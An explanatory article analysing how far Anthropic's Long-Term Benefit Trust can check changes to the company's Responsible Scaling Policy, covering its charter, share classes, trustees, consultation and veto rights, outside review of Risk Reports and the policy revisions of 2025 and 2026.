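# Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust as a check on changes to its Responsible Scaling Policy

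## The company, its board, the Trust and the scaling policy

Anthropic is an American artificial intelligence company best known for its Claude models. Its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) sets out the company's rules for managing catastrophic risks from those models. Anthropic's board of directors can change the policy only after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT). The Trust has up to five trustees, who hold no Anthropic stock but elect a majority of the board.

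On November 19, 2026, Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq stock exchange after an offering that raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Investors expect a return, and safety rules can cost the company money by delaying a product or requiring expensive security. So it matters whether anyone could stop the company from weakening those rules. The Trust is the obvious candidate, but its power to do so depends on a few legal documents and on who has the votes to change them.

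### Directors and the public benefit corporation

Stockholders own a corporation but do not run it. They elect a board of directors, which chooses and oversees the chief executive and other leaders. Those leaders hire and manage everybody else. In its 2023 announcement of the Trust, Anthropic explained what ties directors to stockholders. Stockholders can vote directors out or sue them for breaching their fiduciary duties, the legal duties of care and loyalty. Companies also often pay directors in stock, so directors get richer when stockholders do. Customers and the general public have no right to elect, remove or sue directors, because those rights belong only to stockholders.

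Anthropic is a Delaware public benefit corporation, which is a type of for-profit company. According to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the securities filing for its stock listing, the company must balance its stockholders' financial interests, the best interests of the people its conduct materially affects, and a specific public purpose. That purpose is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity.

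The law does not specify how much weight directors must give each interest in this balance. A board that held back a model for safety reasons and a board that released the same model to keep up with a competitor could both plausibly argue that they had balanced those interests. Vonk (2026), in *Anthropic goes public*, notes that the public benefit form requires balancing but does not prescribe an outcome. Anthropic had recognized the same gap in 2023. The form permits directors to put the public ahead of profit in a given case, but it does not make them answerable to the public if they don't.

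### Charter, trust agreement and company policy

Anthropic's certificate of incorporation, or charter, is its founding legal document and is public. It sets out the classes of stock, the votes each class carries and how directors are chosen. A right in the charter binds the board, because the board ordinarily cannot amend the charter without a stockholder vote. Anthropic has amended its charter several times. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), posted on the forum LessWrong, reports that the company added a special class of stock for the Trust after its third large funding round, the Series C, and made further changes in September 2026 to prepare for the listing.

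The trust agreement is a separate contract that creates the Trust, sets out the trustees' duties and specifies how the arrangement can be amended or ended. One way is an override that lets others change the Trust without the trustees' consent. In early October 2026, shortly before Anthropic filed for its listing, loops complained that the agreement was still not public. Until then, outsiders had to rely largely on what the company and its lawyers chose to write about it.

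The scaling policy is a company policy that the board can adopt and rewrite without a stockholder vote. The board must consult the trustees on a rewrite but does not need their approval. The rules about dangerous models are therefore in the document that is easiest to change. Most of their protection has to come indirectly, from the rules about who elects the directors, which are in a document that is considerably harder to change.

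### What the scaling policy is for

The scaling policy has been based from the start on the idea that the more dangerous a model's abilities are, the stronger Anthropic's safeguards should be. The company tests its models for abilities that could contribute to a catastrophe, such as giving real help to someone who wants to build a biological weapon. The safeguards include measures against misuse by customers and security against theft of the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and would let a thief run it.

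A company can weaken a policy of this kind substantially by changing its wording, without repealing any of it. For example, if a policy promises to protect a model's weights against a list of possible attackers and the board removes one type of attacker, the promise to keep the weights secure remains, but the company has less to do. A casual reader might not notice the change. Redefining a dangerous ability or replacing "will" with "aims to" can weaken the policy in the same way. A check that applied only to outright repeal would therefore miss most of the risk.

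Anthropic numbers its revisions. The versions up to early 2026 are:

- 1.0, September 2023
- 2.0, October 2024
- 2.1, March 2025
- 2.2, May 2025
- 3.0, February 2026

### Why Anthropic created the Trust

In the 2023 announcement, Anthropic based its argument on externalities, the costs and benefits that a deal between two parties imposes on someone who never agreed to it, such as pollution. Customers, workers and suppliers can bargain with a company over the price of what it does to them, but the general public cannot. Anthropic expected AI to create externalities of unprecedented size, from national security risks to "fundamental threats to humanity", and thought that law and social norms had not caught up. It argued that the larger the externalities, the less one should trust a board that answers only to stockholders.

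On this view, someone other than investors had to be able to hire and fire directors, because changing what directors may consider was not enough. Only stockholders can hire and fire directors, so Anthropic created what it called "a different kind of stockholder", a body whose stock carries votes for directors but almost no financial value. A forerunner, the Long-Term Benefit Committee, appears in Anthropic's investment documents from 2021, soon after the company was founded. Anthropic reworked the legal structure over the next two years, before the committee was due to elect any directors.

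Morley, Berger and Simmerman, who drafted the arrangement as Anthropic's outside lawyers, give much the same account in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* but put more weight on profit. They say the founders believed that AI might soon become immensely powerful, that outside rules did not yet restrain the companies building it, and that Anthropic could lead on safety only if it also led commercially. The founders wanted a structure that would commit the company to responsibility and still let investors make money. As a compromise, the Trust gets votes on directors, and the stockholders get the override in case the trustees go wrong.

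Anthropic's announcement reserves the Trust for long-range questions and extreme events, and rules out intervention in day-to-day decisions and commercial strategy. It gives the example of the Trust making sure that the leadership has an incentive to evaluate future models carefully for catastrophic risks, or to secure them against nation-states, instead of putting first place in the market above everything else. The scaling policy covers almost exactly these subjects, so a weakening of it seems to fall well within the Trust's remit.

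Anthropic called the Trust an experiment and wrote that it was "not yet ready to hold this out as an example to emulate". That was one of its reasons for making the Trust amendable.

### The trustees

The Trust is legally a purpose trust, which means it serves an aim rather than particular people. An ordinary trust holds property for beneficiaries, who can go to court if the trustees neglect them. The Trust's aim mirrors Anthropic's own public purpose, and its trustees must use their powers to ensure that the company balances profit against that purpose and the interests of the people it affects.

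The Trust has five seats for voting trustees. A Delaware trust institution also serves as administrative trustee, with narrow powers meant to keep the Trust under Delaware law. The voting trustees hold no equity in Anthropic and take no share of its profits. When it announced a new trustee in July 2026, Anthropic said it pays the voting trustees only for their time and service. Under an agreement with the company, they can request any information or resources reasonably appropriate to the Trust's purpose. The company may refuse in some cases, for instance to protect customers' confidential information or to avoid a clearly unreasonable expense.

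Anthropic's board picked the first five trustees after a year-long search. Since then, the sitting trustees have chosen new ones. Morley and colleagues explain that terms last one year so that each trustee regularly faces the judgment of the others. The trustees must also consult Anthropic's directors and chief executive about appointments and consider their views. The Trust has a similar right to be heard on the scaling policy.

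This does a good job of removing the financial motive but does less about the social one. No government, university or other outside body appoints trustees. The company's board chose the first trustees, and the trustees have so far chosen their successors after consulting the company. Someone likely to cause Anthropic serious trouble might not be chosen this way, though the published rules don't prevent the trustees from electing such a person over the company's objections.

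The first five trustees were Neil Buddy Shah of the Clinton Health Access Initiative, who became chair; Jason Matheny of the RAND Corporation, a research institute; Kanika Bahl of Evidence Action, a global health charity; Paul Christiano of the Alignment Research Center, which works on AI safety; and Zach Robinson of Effective Ventures US. Only Shah remains of the five. Richard Fontaine, who runs the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, joined later. When Anthropic announced his appointment, it stressed the growing overlap between AI and national security. In January 2026 Anthropic (2026) announced that Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of the California Supreme Court, was joining and that Bahl and Robinson had finished their terms. Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the Federal Reserve, joined in July.

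Cuéllar left the Trust in August, after about seven months, to become Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer. Anthropic wrote that the Trust would select a successor under its normal process. The rule against trustees holding equity evidently does not stop them from working for the company afterwards. Cuéllar's move proves nothing about how he behaved as a trustee, but the prospect of a senior job is a kind of financial interest that the rule does not cover.

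On October 21, 2026 the Trust gained Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard astrophysicist and former dean of science. The Harvard Crimson's *Former Harvard AI Adviser Joins Anthropic Oversight Trust Weeks After Stepping Down* (2026) adds that Stubbs had until that month been an adviser on generative AI to Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences, and in that role had helped to secure access to models including Claude. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, lists the trustees as of that day:

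- Neil Buddy Shah (chair)
- Richard Fontaine
- Ben Bernanke
- Christopher Stubbs
- one vacant seat, open since Cuéllar's departure

Vonk mentions five trustees in late November but doesn't name them, so five is probably the number of seats rather than the number of serving trustees. If Anthropic announced every appointment, the Trust had three members from late January to July 2026, then four, then three again from August until Stubbs joined. It has not had every seat filled at any time since January.

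The trustees' mix of skills has shifted too. The original five included a well-known researcher on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend. The four trustees of October 2026 made their careers in global health, national security, economics and physics. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, a close and often critical reader of Anthropic's documents, concludes that the Trust still looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body", and lists this among the main lessons of the filing (Mowshowitz (2026), *Anthropic Files Its S-1*). That description seems fair. It matters for the scaling policy because consultation depends on argument, and trustees who cannot judge a technical change themselves have to rely on an outside adviser or on the staff who proposed it.

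### Who holds the votes

Since the listing Anthropic has had five classes of common stock.

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Economic rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, among others | One per share | Yes |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | On a few limited matters | None |
| F | A company belonging to the seven co-founders (one share) | 50.1% of the general stockholder vote | None |
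| N | Mainly business partners, such as Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires it | Same as Class A |
| T | The Trust | Elects and removes the Class T directors | None |

The trustees elect their own successors after consulting the company. Through the Class T stock, they also elect and can remove four of the company's seven directors. A general stockholder vote fills the other three seats, and the co-founders' Class F share decides that vote because it carries more votes than all other shares combined. Buyers of Class A stock can also vote for these three seats, but according to the prospectus they generally cannot affect the result. The board appoints and oversees the chief executive.

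The board can revise the scaling policy after consulting the Trust. It ordinarily needs stockholders' approval to amend the charter, and since the listing that approval has depended mainly on the co-founders. Mowshowitz reads the filing to mean that the co-founders can overrule the Trust if the employees vote with them.

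## What say the scaling policy gives the Trust

The Trust's stock carries no vote on the scaling policy. Anthropic explains in its listing documents that the stock lets the Trust elect and remove directors but otherwise gives it no vote on matters that go to stockholders generally. Nearly all of the direct say the trustees have over the policy comes from the policy itself.

A company can give a body like the Trust more or less say over its decisions. If it owes the trustees notice, it must tell them about a decision or an event, before or after it happens. If it owes them consultation, it must hear their views before deciding, but can still do as it likes. If it needs their approval, a decision takes effect only if they agree.

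When Anthropic announced Cuéllar's appointment in January 2026, it described the trustees' work as selecting directors and "advising the Board and leadership". On most matters the scaling policy covers, the trustees can at most advise. But the policy also gives them a veto over a few things, including one that could matter a lot.

### The clause on changing the policy

In the first version of the policy, published in September 2023, Anthropic wrote that changes "must be approved by the board following consultations with" the Trust. The latest version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), 3.4, took effect on July 8, 2026. Under its governance section, changes are proposed by the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member in charge of carrying out the policy, and then "approved by the Board in consultation with the LTBT".

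The basic arrangement, in which the board decides after consulting the trustees, has lasted three years. Anthropic's changelog, an appendix that describes each revision, helps to trace how the amendment clause changed over that time. Version 2.0 expanded the Responsible Scaling Officer's duties and added internal governance procedures, so the rule about who proposes changes may well date from then. The entries for versions 2.1 and 2.2 deal with dangerous abilities and security and list no change to the amendment procedure. Under those versions too, the board approved changes and had to consult the Trust. Version 3.0 rewrote the whole policy in February 2026. The changelog lists no change to the clause in the four revisions since then, so its present wording has probably stood since the rewrite.

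| | Anthropic's 2023 description | Version 3.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Who proposes | Not specified | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer |
| Who approves | Board | Board |
| When the Trust is heard | Before approval ("following consultations") | No order fixed ("in consultation with") |
| What Anthropic publishes | Not specified | The new version, on or before the day it takes effect, and a log of differences |

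The wording about timing has become slightly looser. The earlier phrase, "following consultations", puts the consultation before the vote. "In consultation with" could also cover a conversation that runs alongside the board's own discussion, or one that starts when the directors have mostly made up their minds, which might be useful to a board in a hurry. It probably doesn't allow consultation after the vote, since there would be nothing left to consult about.

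The rule about proposals probably matters more. Management proposes changes to the policy, and the trustees have no right to propose their own to the board. This does no harm when the danger is that management will weaken the policy, because management then has to propose the change and the trustees can respond. But trustees who wanted to close a gap in the policy, for example by adding a stricter rule on models that Anthropic uses only internally, would have to persuade the chief executive or the Responsible Scaling Officer to propose it. On a strict reading the directors cannot propose changes either, but since the board appoints the chief executive, it can presumably get a proposal written if it wants one.

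Publication helps outsiders less than it could. Anthropic can release the new text on the day it takes effect, so the public may have no chance to object beforehand. Anthropic's (2026) online list of the policy's versions includes redlines, which are marked-up comparisons with the previous text, for versions 2.2, 3.1, 3.2 and 3.3, but not for 2.0, 2.1 or 3.0. The changelog entry for 3.0 is two sentences long, and one of them is a link to a summary elsewhere. It is therefore harder to see exactly what changed in the major revisions, 2.0 and 3.0, than in most of the minor ones.

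No entry in the changelog records when Anthropic consulted the trustees or what they thought, and the policy does not require Anthropic to record either. An outsider cannot tell from these documents whether the trustees welcomed a given change, put up with it or opposed it. There is a reasonable case for keeping the content of advice private, since people tend to be franker when they don't expect their remarks to be published. But the board is free to ignore the trustees' advice, so the advice works largely by being awkward to ignore, and ignoring it is much less awkward if nobody outside knows what it was. Anthropic could publish the date of the consultation and whether the trustees objected without revealing anything else they said.

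### What Anthropic must tell the trustees

Trustees can give useful advice on a policy change only if they know how the policy is working. Version 2.0 introduced Capability Reports, on what a model could do, and Safeguards Reports, on the protections around it. Under the version 2 policies, the trustees received both before the company released a model.

Since version 3.0, the main document has been the Risk Report, which Anthropic publishes every three to six months. Each report covers every model the company has released to the public, plus internal models that pose significantly greater risks than anything in earlier reports. It describes the ways the models might contribute to a catastrophe, the tests and the safeguards, and explains whether Anthropic thinks the benefits justify the remaining risks.

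Anthropic's experts draft the report, and other staff look for weaknesses in it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then approve it and decide on any development or release that depends on it. After that, they must "promptly share" their decisions, the report and the internal feedback with the board and the Trust. The trustees therefore ordinarily get notice after the decision. That notice is fairly detailed, because they can see from the feedback where Anthropic's own staff thought the reasoning was weak.

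Risk Reports also aren't timed to model releases, so a new model can come out between two of them. If that model is significantly more capable than those whose risks Anthropic has already publicly analyzed, the company must publish an analysis of it at release. If Anthropic concludes that an internal model poses significantly greater risks, it has 30 days from then to publish an analysis. The policy does not require Anthropic to send either kind of analysis to the trustees before everyone else. This looks like a step back from version 2, under which the trustees received the reports before a release.

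The regular briefings may make up for it. Anthropic must brief the Trust on plans and developments related to the Risk Reports, including model training, tests of dangerous abilities, safeguards and risk analyses. Trustees can hear about plans while a decision is still open, so the briefings are their best chance under the policy to learn about a model before its release. The value of that chance depends on how often the briefings happen. The policy requires only that they be regular, so monthly briefings would qualify, and perhaps twice-yearly ones would too.

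Like the board and all full-time employees, the trustees also receive the Frontier Safety Roadmap, a separate document that sets out Anthropic's goals for security, alignment, safeguards and public policy. The public gets a redacted version. Anthropic describes the goals as public targets, not hard commitments. Because the Roadmap is not part of the scaling policy, the company can revise it without a board vote or a consultation. Anthropic promises to try not to lower a goal simply because it has failed to meet it, and the next Risk Report must discuss any changes. The trustees might therefore have a right to be consulted about a minor edit to the policy's text, but only to be told, possibly months later, that Anthropic had dropped an important security goal.

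The policy also gives the trustees no formal part in the judgments that trigger its strictest rules. For instance, when Anthropic is about to have a highly capable model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it has committed to delay development and release, if necessary, until it has a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk. Anthropic itself judges whether it has such a lead and whether a model has crossed one of the policy's danger thresholds. The trustees can read about these judgments in the Risk Reports and ask about them in briefings.

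#### Breaches of the policy

The weakest of these rights concerns breaches. Employees can report a suspected breach, anonymously or by name, to the Responsible Scaling Officer or to at least one executive who does not answer to that officer. If the report is about the officer's conduct, employees must also be able to send it to a director. Anthropic must investigate and update the board every quarter on all reports, whether or not they turned out to be true. When it confirms a breach that involves a material safety risk, it must tell the board promptly and may tell the public.

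This procedure does not mention the Trust. The trustees elect most of the directors and could ask them about breaches, but the policy does not require the directors to pass anything on. Risk Reports must describe noteworthy departures from the safeguards in the previous report, so the trustees will learn of some breaches that way, up to about six months late. The policy also provides for an outside firm to check about once a year whether Anthropic followed its main procedures, but it does not specify who receives the results.

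The trustees have the general right to request information that Morley and colleagues describe, though the company can refuse on certain grounds. The right is broad, but it works best for people who already suspect something. The trustees could get around this by making a standing request for every quarterly update to the board, which none of the published grounds for refusal seems to cover.

The breaches Anthropic has disclosed were minor. In October 2024 it listed several ways it had fallen short of version 1.0, including a round of tests it finished three days late and tests that left out some basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities. It judged that these posed minimal risk. The list was public, so the trustees could read it. The gap in the procedure would matter if Anthropic decided not to publish a breach.

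#### Advance notice under the charter

The charter gives the Trust a separate right to notice, which the board cannot remove by editing the scaling policy. According to Morley and colleagues, the trustees must receive advance notice of certain key board actions that may materially affect the company's business or organization. Two examples in the charter as of early October 2026, according to loops, are transferring a sufficiently capable model and transferring a majority of the shares.

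It makes sense to single out the transfer of a model, because the scaling policy governs only what Anthropic does. If the company transferred a powerful model's weights to another firm, that firm could run the model under its own rules or none, even if the policy stayed the same. A transfer of most of the shares could have a broader effect, because the new owners might want a different policy.

Advance notice is more useful than notice afterwards if there is time to act on it. Zach Stein-Perlman, a blogger who obtained the charter from the State of Delaware in 2024, found that it gave the Trust five calendar days to step in before a sale or transfer of stock with at least half the total voting power. If the company gave notice on a Friday evening, the trustees would have three working days. In *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, Stein-Perlman would prefer a threshold of 2% of the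 votes, but admits to not knowing how much trouble that would cause the company. The notice does not itself let the trustees block anything. loops presumes that they would act through the directors they elect, which in practice means persuading or replacing those directors within five days.

Both readers worked from the charter as it stood before the listing, and loops expected Anthropic to amend it again just before the shares began trading, so the notice requirements may have changed since. Neither reader mentions a change to the scaling policy as something that triggers notice. If the charter has no such trigger, the trustees' right to hear about a proposed change rests only on the policy's consultation clause.

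### When Anthropic needs the trustees' agreement

The trustees' strongest power under the policy concerns what Anthropic calls marginal risk, the risk that a company's systems add to what other developers' systems pose anyway. Suppose Anthropic finds that its new model could give real help to someone building a biological weapon, but a competitor already sells an equally capable model with weaker safeguards. Anthropic might argue that holding its model back would make the world hardly any safer. This argument can be correct, but every developer can make it, and if they all accept it, none of them will hold back their models.

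Since version 3.0, the scaling policy has allowed this reasoning. Anthropic now separates what it will do regardless of competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and does not promise to meet the industry-wide standard on its own. In exchange, the policy sets a stricter procedure for cases where marginal risk "plays a major role in a decision to move forward". The board and the Trust must then both explicitly approve the Risk Report, as well as the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer.

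This gives the Trust a true veto over what may be the most important kind of decision the policy covers. A company under commercial pressure is quite likely to argue that a competitor would do it anyway, and Anthropic has to convince trustees who hold no stock in the company of that.

How often the veto applies depends on what counts as "major" reliance on marginal risk. The policy sets a lower bar for a related duty. If Anthropic considers the industry-wide risk high and relies even "partly" on marginal risk, the Risk Report must compare the company's models and safeguards with those of its competitors, explain how the comparison affected the decision, and describe what Anthropic has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. Partial reliance that falls short of "major" requires these disclosures but not the trustees' agreement. Deciding when "partly" becomes "major" is a matter of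 interpretation, and the policy leaves such judgment calls to the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is also one of the two people whose decision the veto would check. The trustees receive the report either way and can dispute the classification, but no rule makes their view final.

Timing is also a problem, because the trustees approve reports, and reports cover models that Anthropic has already released. If the trustees reject a report, the policy does not specify whether the company must withdraw the model, add safeguards, or only revise and resubmit the report. The sensible reading is that Anthropic may not rely on the argument until both bodies have accepted it, so it would have to seek approval before release. But the regular schedule for Risk Reports doesn't guarantee that order. The veto also exists only in the policy, so the board could remove it by amending the policy after consulting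 the trustees.

### Outside review since April 2026

Version 3.2, effective April 29, 2026, strengthened the Trust's position. The trustees can now request an outside review of a Risk Report, and Anthropic needs their approval for its choice of reviewers. The revision also made the briefings a formal requirement. It is the only revision in the changelog whose description is entirely about the Trust.

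If the trustees ask for a review of all or part of a Risk Report, Anthropic must arrange one. The trustees do not need to give a reason or get the board's consent. The company then looks for reviewers with significant experience in testing AI models for dangerous abilities. The reviewing organization, the people who do the work and their superiors must have no financial interest in Anthropic. Those people and their superiors also must not be relatives, partners or housemates of anyone at the company. Anthropic must avoid reviewers whose revenue and reputation depend entirely on AI companies continuing to hire them.

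Anthropic consults the board on the appointment and obtains the Trust's approval. This reverses the roles in the amendment clause, since here the directors advise and the trustees hold the veto. Anthropic draws up the candidates, so the trustees can keep refusing them but cannot appoint anyone the company has not put forward.

The reviewers receive the report within a week of the board and the Trust receiving it, with redactions only where the law requires them or Anthropic needs them to preserve its legal rights. Anthropic asks them to comment publicly within 30 days on whether the report contains enough information, how good its reasoning is, where they disagree and how the company could reduce the risks further. They must keep confidential information private but are otherwise free to publish, including complaints about how Anthropic treated them. Since version 3.4, several reviewers can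 split a report, as long as at least one outsider reads each part.

This power suits these trustees, because a Risk Report is a technical document written by people who know far more about the models than the trustees do. With an independent reviewer, they don't have to either trust the company's experts or argue with them without help.

It has some awkward limits, though. The review may be "public or private", and the policy does not settle whether the trustees or the company decides which. The reviewers have 30 days, starting about when the trustees receive the report, so trustees voting on marginal risk may have to insist on waiting for the outside review. Anthropic says it will try to work toward having that review finished before the board and the Trust conduct theirs, and may later require this.

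The power also covers only Risk Reports, not proposed changes to the policy. If management proposed a new definition of a dangerous ability, the trustees could not use this clause to send the draft to an outside expert. They might be able to do so under their general right to request resources from the company, since a few days of an expert's time would seem a reasonable request before a consultation.

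#### When review is compulsory

Anthropic must obtain an outside review when a Risk Report covers a "highly capable" model and is significantly redacted. A report counts as significantly redacted if the public version leaves out so much that a reader could not reasonably judge whether to agree with its conclusions. The chief executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer, the board and the Trust can each make that finding, even if the others disagree.

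They have no such power over the other half of the test. A model is highly capable if Anthropic concludes that it crosses the policy's threshold for automated AI research. That threshold is met if models could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. It is also met if Anthropic observes or expects AI progress at double the normal rate, automated research is plausibly a substantial cause, and the trend seems likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

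This became a practical question in November 2026. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors on November 10 that it had met the threshold, basing this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. A day earlier, the company had said in its technical report on its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, that it did not think the model met the threshold, though it was uncertain. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because the technical report is about a single model and the investor statement is about where the company's research is heading.

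Unfortunately, how the threshold is met matters for outside review. The definition of "highly capable" applies to individual models, but the second way to meet the threshold depends on the pace of progress, so no single model can meet it that way. One could argue that Anthropic's leading models became highly capable on November 10, in which case its next heavily redacted Risk Report needs an outside reviewer, or equally that the rule doesn't apply until a model meets the threshold on its own. The trustees don't have to win this argument, because since version 3.2 they can ask for the review anyway. This makes the power more useful than it might have looked in April.

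### Three invented cases

Invented cases make it easier to see where the written rules run out.

#### The trustees oppose a change and the board approves it

Suppose the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose to publish Risk Reports once a year instead of every three to six months. The trustees discuss the draft with the directors over several weeks and unanimously object that a year is far too long given how fast AI is advancing. Under the policy, the board can still approve the change.

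The change is valid because the right people proposed it and the board heard the trustees before voting. Anthropic then only has to publish the new version and log the difference. The policy does not require the directors to answer the objection, give reasons, or hold a second vote after a cooling-off period, and it does not require Anthropic to disclose the objection.

It is also unclear whether the trustees could reveal it themselves. The policy bars Anthropic from using non-disparagement agreements to stop current or former employees from raising safety concerns in public, but it has no matching provision for trustees. The trustees could request an outside review of the last report issued before the longer gap began, and the reviewer might recommend going back to the old schedule. The recommendation would embarrass the company but not bind it. To do more than that, the trustees would have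 to use their power over who sits on the board.

#### Management considers a change too small for consultation

The policy requires a Risk Report to cover any internal model that Anthropic uses for "large-scale, fully autonomous research". Suppose management decides that research is not fully autonomous if a person looks at the results once a week, calls this a clarification, and does not tell the trustees. The next report would then leave out several internal models.

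If management writes the weekly check into the policy, it has to consult the Trust, because the consultation clause covers changes to the policy and makes no exception for small ones. Anthropic's past practice supports this reading. Version 2.2 amended a footnote, and the company described most of version 3.1 as clarification, yet it published each as a numbered version with an entry in the changelog.

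The trustees are in a much worse position if management reinterprets the policy without changing its wording. The Responsible Scaling Officer may make judgment calls on what the policy means, and the clause does not define when a new interpretation becomes a change. Something like this happened on a small scale in 2024, when Anthropic replaced the tasks that version 1.0 specified for testing how well a model could act on its own. Anthropic later acknowledged that version 1.0 was ambiguous and could be read as requiring an update to the policy as well. The new tasks may have made for a better test, as Anthropic believed, but the people who wanted them also decided that the policy did not need an amendment.

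In the hypothetical case, the trustees might learn of the new interpretation from a briefing, or notice that a model had disappeared from the Risk Report. They could then request an outside review, and a competent reviewer would probably ask about any missing models. But the policy doesn't assign anyone outside management to decide whether Anthropic should have consulted the Trust.

#### The trustees hear about a change the day before the vote

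Suppose the board will vote on a forty-page revision on Friday morning. On Thursday afternoon the Responsible Scaling Officer sends the draft to the trustees and takes them through the main points on a video call. Two trustees ask for another week, but the board goes ahead with the vote on Friday.

On a literal reading, this arguably satisfies either wording of the clause, because the trustees gave their views before the vote. The policy sets no minimum period for consulting the trustees, even on a rewrite of the entire policy, although it does set times elsewhere. Outside reviewers have 30 days to comment on a Risk Report, and the board receives updates on breaches every quarter. The policy also doesn't specify which documents the trustees must receive or how many of them must take part, so a phone call to the chair might be enough.

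The better argument is that consultation has to include a real chance to affect the result. If there is no time to read the draft properly before the vote, the trustees have in effect been notified rather than consulted. Directors acting in good faith would surely grant the extra week unless there was an emergency, but the trustees have to rely on that good faith. They can ask for the earlier drafts and for a delay, but under the policy the board can refuse the delay. Whether a court would accept a one-day consultation depends on who could bring the case.

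Regular briefings would make this less likely, since trustees who had heard for months that a revision was coming would already have some background on the Thursday. The board could also remove most of the problem with a one-sentence promise to give the trustees the full draft and a marked-up comparison at least two weeks before any vote.

The table sets out the trustees' say on each matter. Except in its last row, it follows version 3.4 of the policy.

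| Matter | The trustees' say | How it works |
|---|---|---|
| Changing the scaling policy | Consultation | The board decides; no minimum time |
| Reinterpreting the policy without changing its words | None specified | The Responsible Scaling Officer decides |
| Changing the Frontier Safety Roadmap | Notice | Possibly only after the change |
| Ordinary Risk Report | Notice | After the chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer approve it |
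| Risk Report in which marginal risk plays a major role | Approval | The board must approve it too |
| Whether to hold an outside review of a Risk Report | Can require one | No reason or board consent needed |
| Choice of outside reviewers | Approval | Anthropic proposes the candidates |
| Whether a Risk Report is significantly redacted | Can decide alone | So can the board, chief executive or Responsible Scaling Officer |
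| Whether a model has crossed a danger threshold | Notice | Through Risk Reports and briefings |
| Model training, testing and safeguards | Notice | Regular briefings; no set frequency |
| Breaches of the policy | None specified | Reports go to the board; the trustees can ask for them |
| Transfer of a sufficiently capable model or a majority of the shares | Advance notice | Under the charter as it stood before the listing |

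## How the policy changes of 2025 and 2026 were made

Anthropic revised the scaling policy seven times between March 2025 and July 2026. The notes it published with these revisions do not give the date or result of any board vote or mention consulting the Trust, so outsiders mostly have to infer from the policy's rules how the changes were made.

The notes can be incomplete even about the content of a change. With version 2.1, in March 2025, Anthropic announced on its website that it would reconsider its danger thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards. The website did not mention that this replaced an older promise to define the tests for the next safety level by the time Anthropic had developed models at the current one. Anthropic disclosed that in the changelog at the back of the policy. It thought the older promise was needlessly complex because dangerous abilities do not arrive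 in neat levels, which is a reasonable argument.

### Version 2.2: which employees count as a threat

The version 2 policies grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). ASL-2 was the default, and ASL-3 applied once Anthropic could no longer rule out that a model would significantly help people with basic scientific training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. ASL-3 included a security standard that required Anthropic to show it was well protected against most attackers who might try to steal a model's weights. The policy's list of these attackers included criminal hackers, terrorist organizations, corporate spies and "internal employees", but not state programs that specifically targeted Anthropic.

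Version 2.2, which took effect on May 14, 2025, changed the footnote on the words "internal employees". Until then, the policy had explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders whom a state had compromised. The new footnote excluded all state-compromised insiders and all "sophisticated" insiders, whether or not a state was involved. It defined insiders as sophisticated if they had standing access to systems that process model weights, or could request temporary access. This included ordinary engineers with the right permissions, so the standard stopped covering an engineer with that access who had a grudge and acted alone.

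Anthropic argued that the dangers behind ASL-3 did not warrant protection against spies or disgruntled engineers, because those dangers involve large numbers of people getting access to an unguarded model. Presumably Anthropic assumed that a spy would give a stolen model only to the government that wanted it. The argument is weaker for a disgruntled engineer, who might post the weights online and give many people that access.

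Under version 2.2, Anthropic no longer had to show that its defences would stop the employees best placed to steal a model, but the change did not leave the weights open to every employee. In October 2024 Anthropic had described plans, which it called non-binding, to end standing privileged access to the weights and to require several people to authorize any temporary access. Version 2.2 did not cancel those plans, and in the footnote Anthropic promised better protection against insiders at higher security levels.

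The timing makes the change look worse, because Anthropic narrowed the ASL-3 security standard just before it first had to meet it. When version 2.2 took effect, ASL-2 was still the default for all of Anthropic's models. Eight days later the company released Claude Opus 4, its first model under ASL-3. While preparing for the launch, it may have found that it could not satisfy the old wording, or that the old wording had never matched the threat it was worried about. The second would be a good reason to amend the policy, but an outsider cannot easily tell which it was.

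Anthropic called this a "minor revision". It published a marked-up comparison and explained the change, but didn't say who had proposed it or quote any trustees. A trustee with a background in security would probably have asked how many employees the new definition covered, but one without that background could easily have taken the draft for tidying up.

### Version 3.0: the end of the promise to pause

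The summary of version 2.1 described the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards. Version 2.2 explained what this could involve. If a model needed ASL-3 safeguards that were not ready, and temporary measures were not enough, Anthropic would withdraw the model and offer a weaker one instead. If the problem was security, it would delete the weights. It would also pause training of any model at least as capable until the security standard was in place.

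Version 3.0 took effect on February 24, 2026 and dropped the general promise to pause. Anthropic says that pausing poses a collective action problem, in which a step that would be best if everyone took it harms a party that takes it alone. It argues that if one careful developer pauses while others continue, the least careful developers set the pace, and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic concedes that this situation "has not yet arisen" but thinks it likely enough to prepare for.

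*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund on the blog of the research organization GovAI, reports a second justification. Under the old policy, declaring that a model had crossed a threshold could trigger very expensive safeguards or even a pause, so the company had an incentive not to declare it. The table draws on their comparison and the text of version 2.2.

| Subject | Version 2.2 | Version 3.0 |
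|---|---|---|
| Safeguards not ready | Restrict release and further training | No general promise to pause |
| Security against theft by leading state hackers | A commitment for more dangerous models | A recommendation for the whole industry |
| AI that automates AI research | Two thresholds, the lower one at the level of a junior researcher | One threshold, close to the old upper one |
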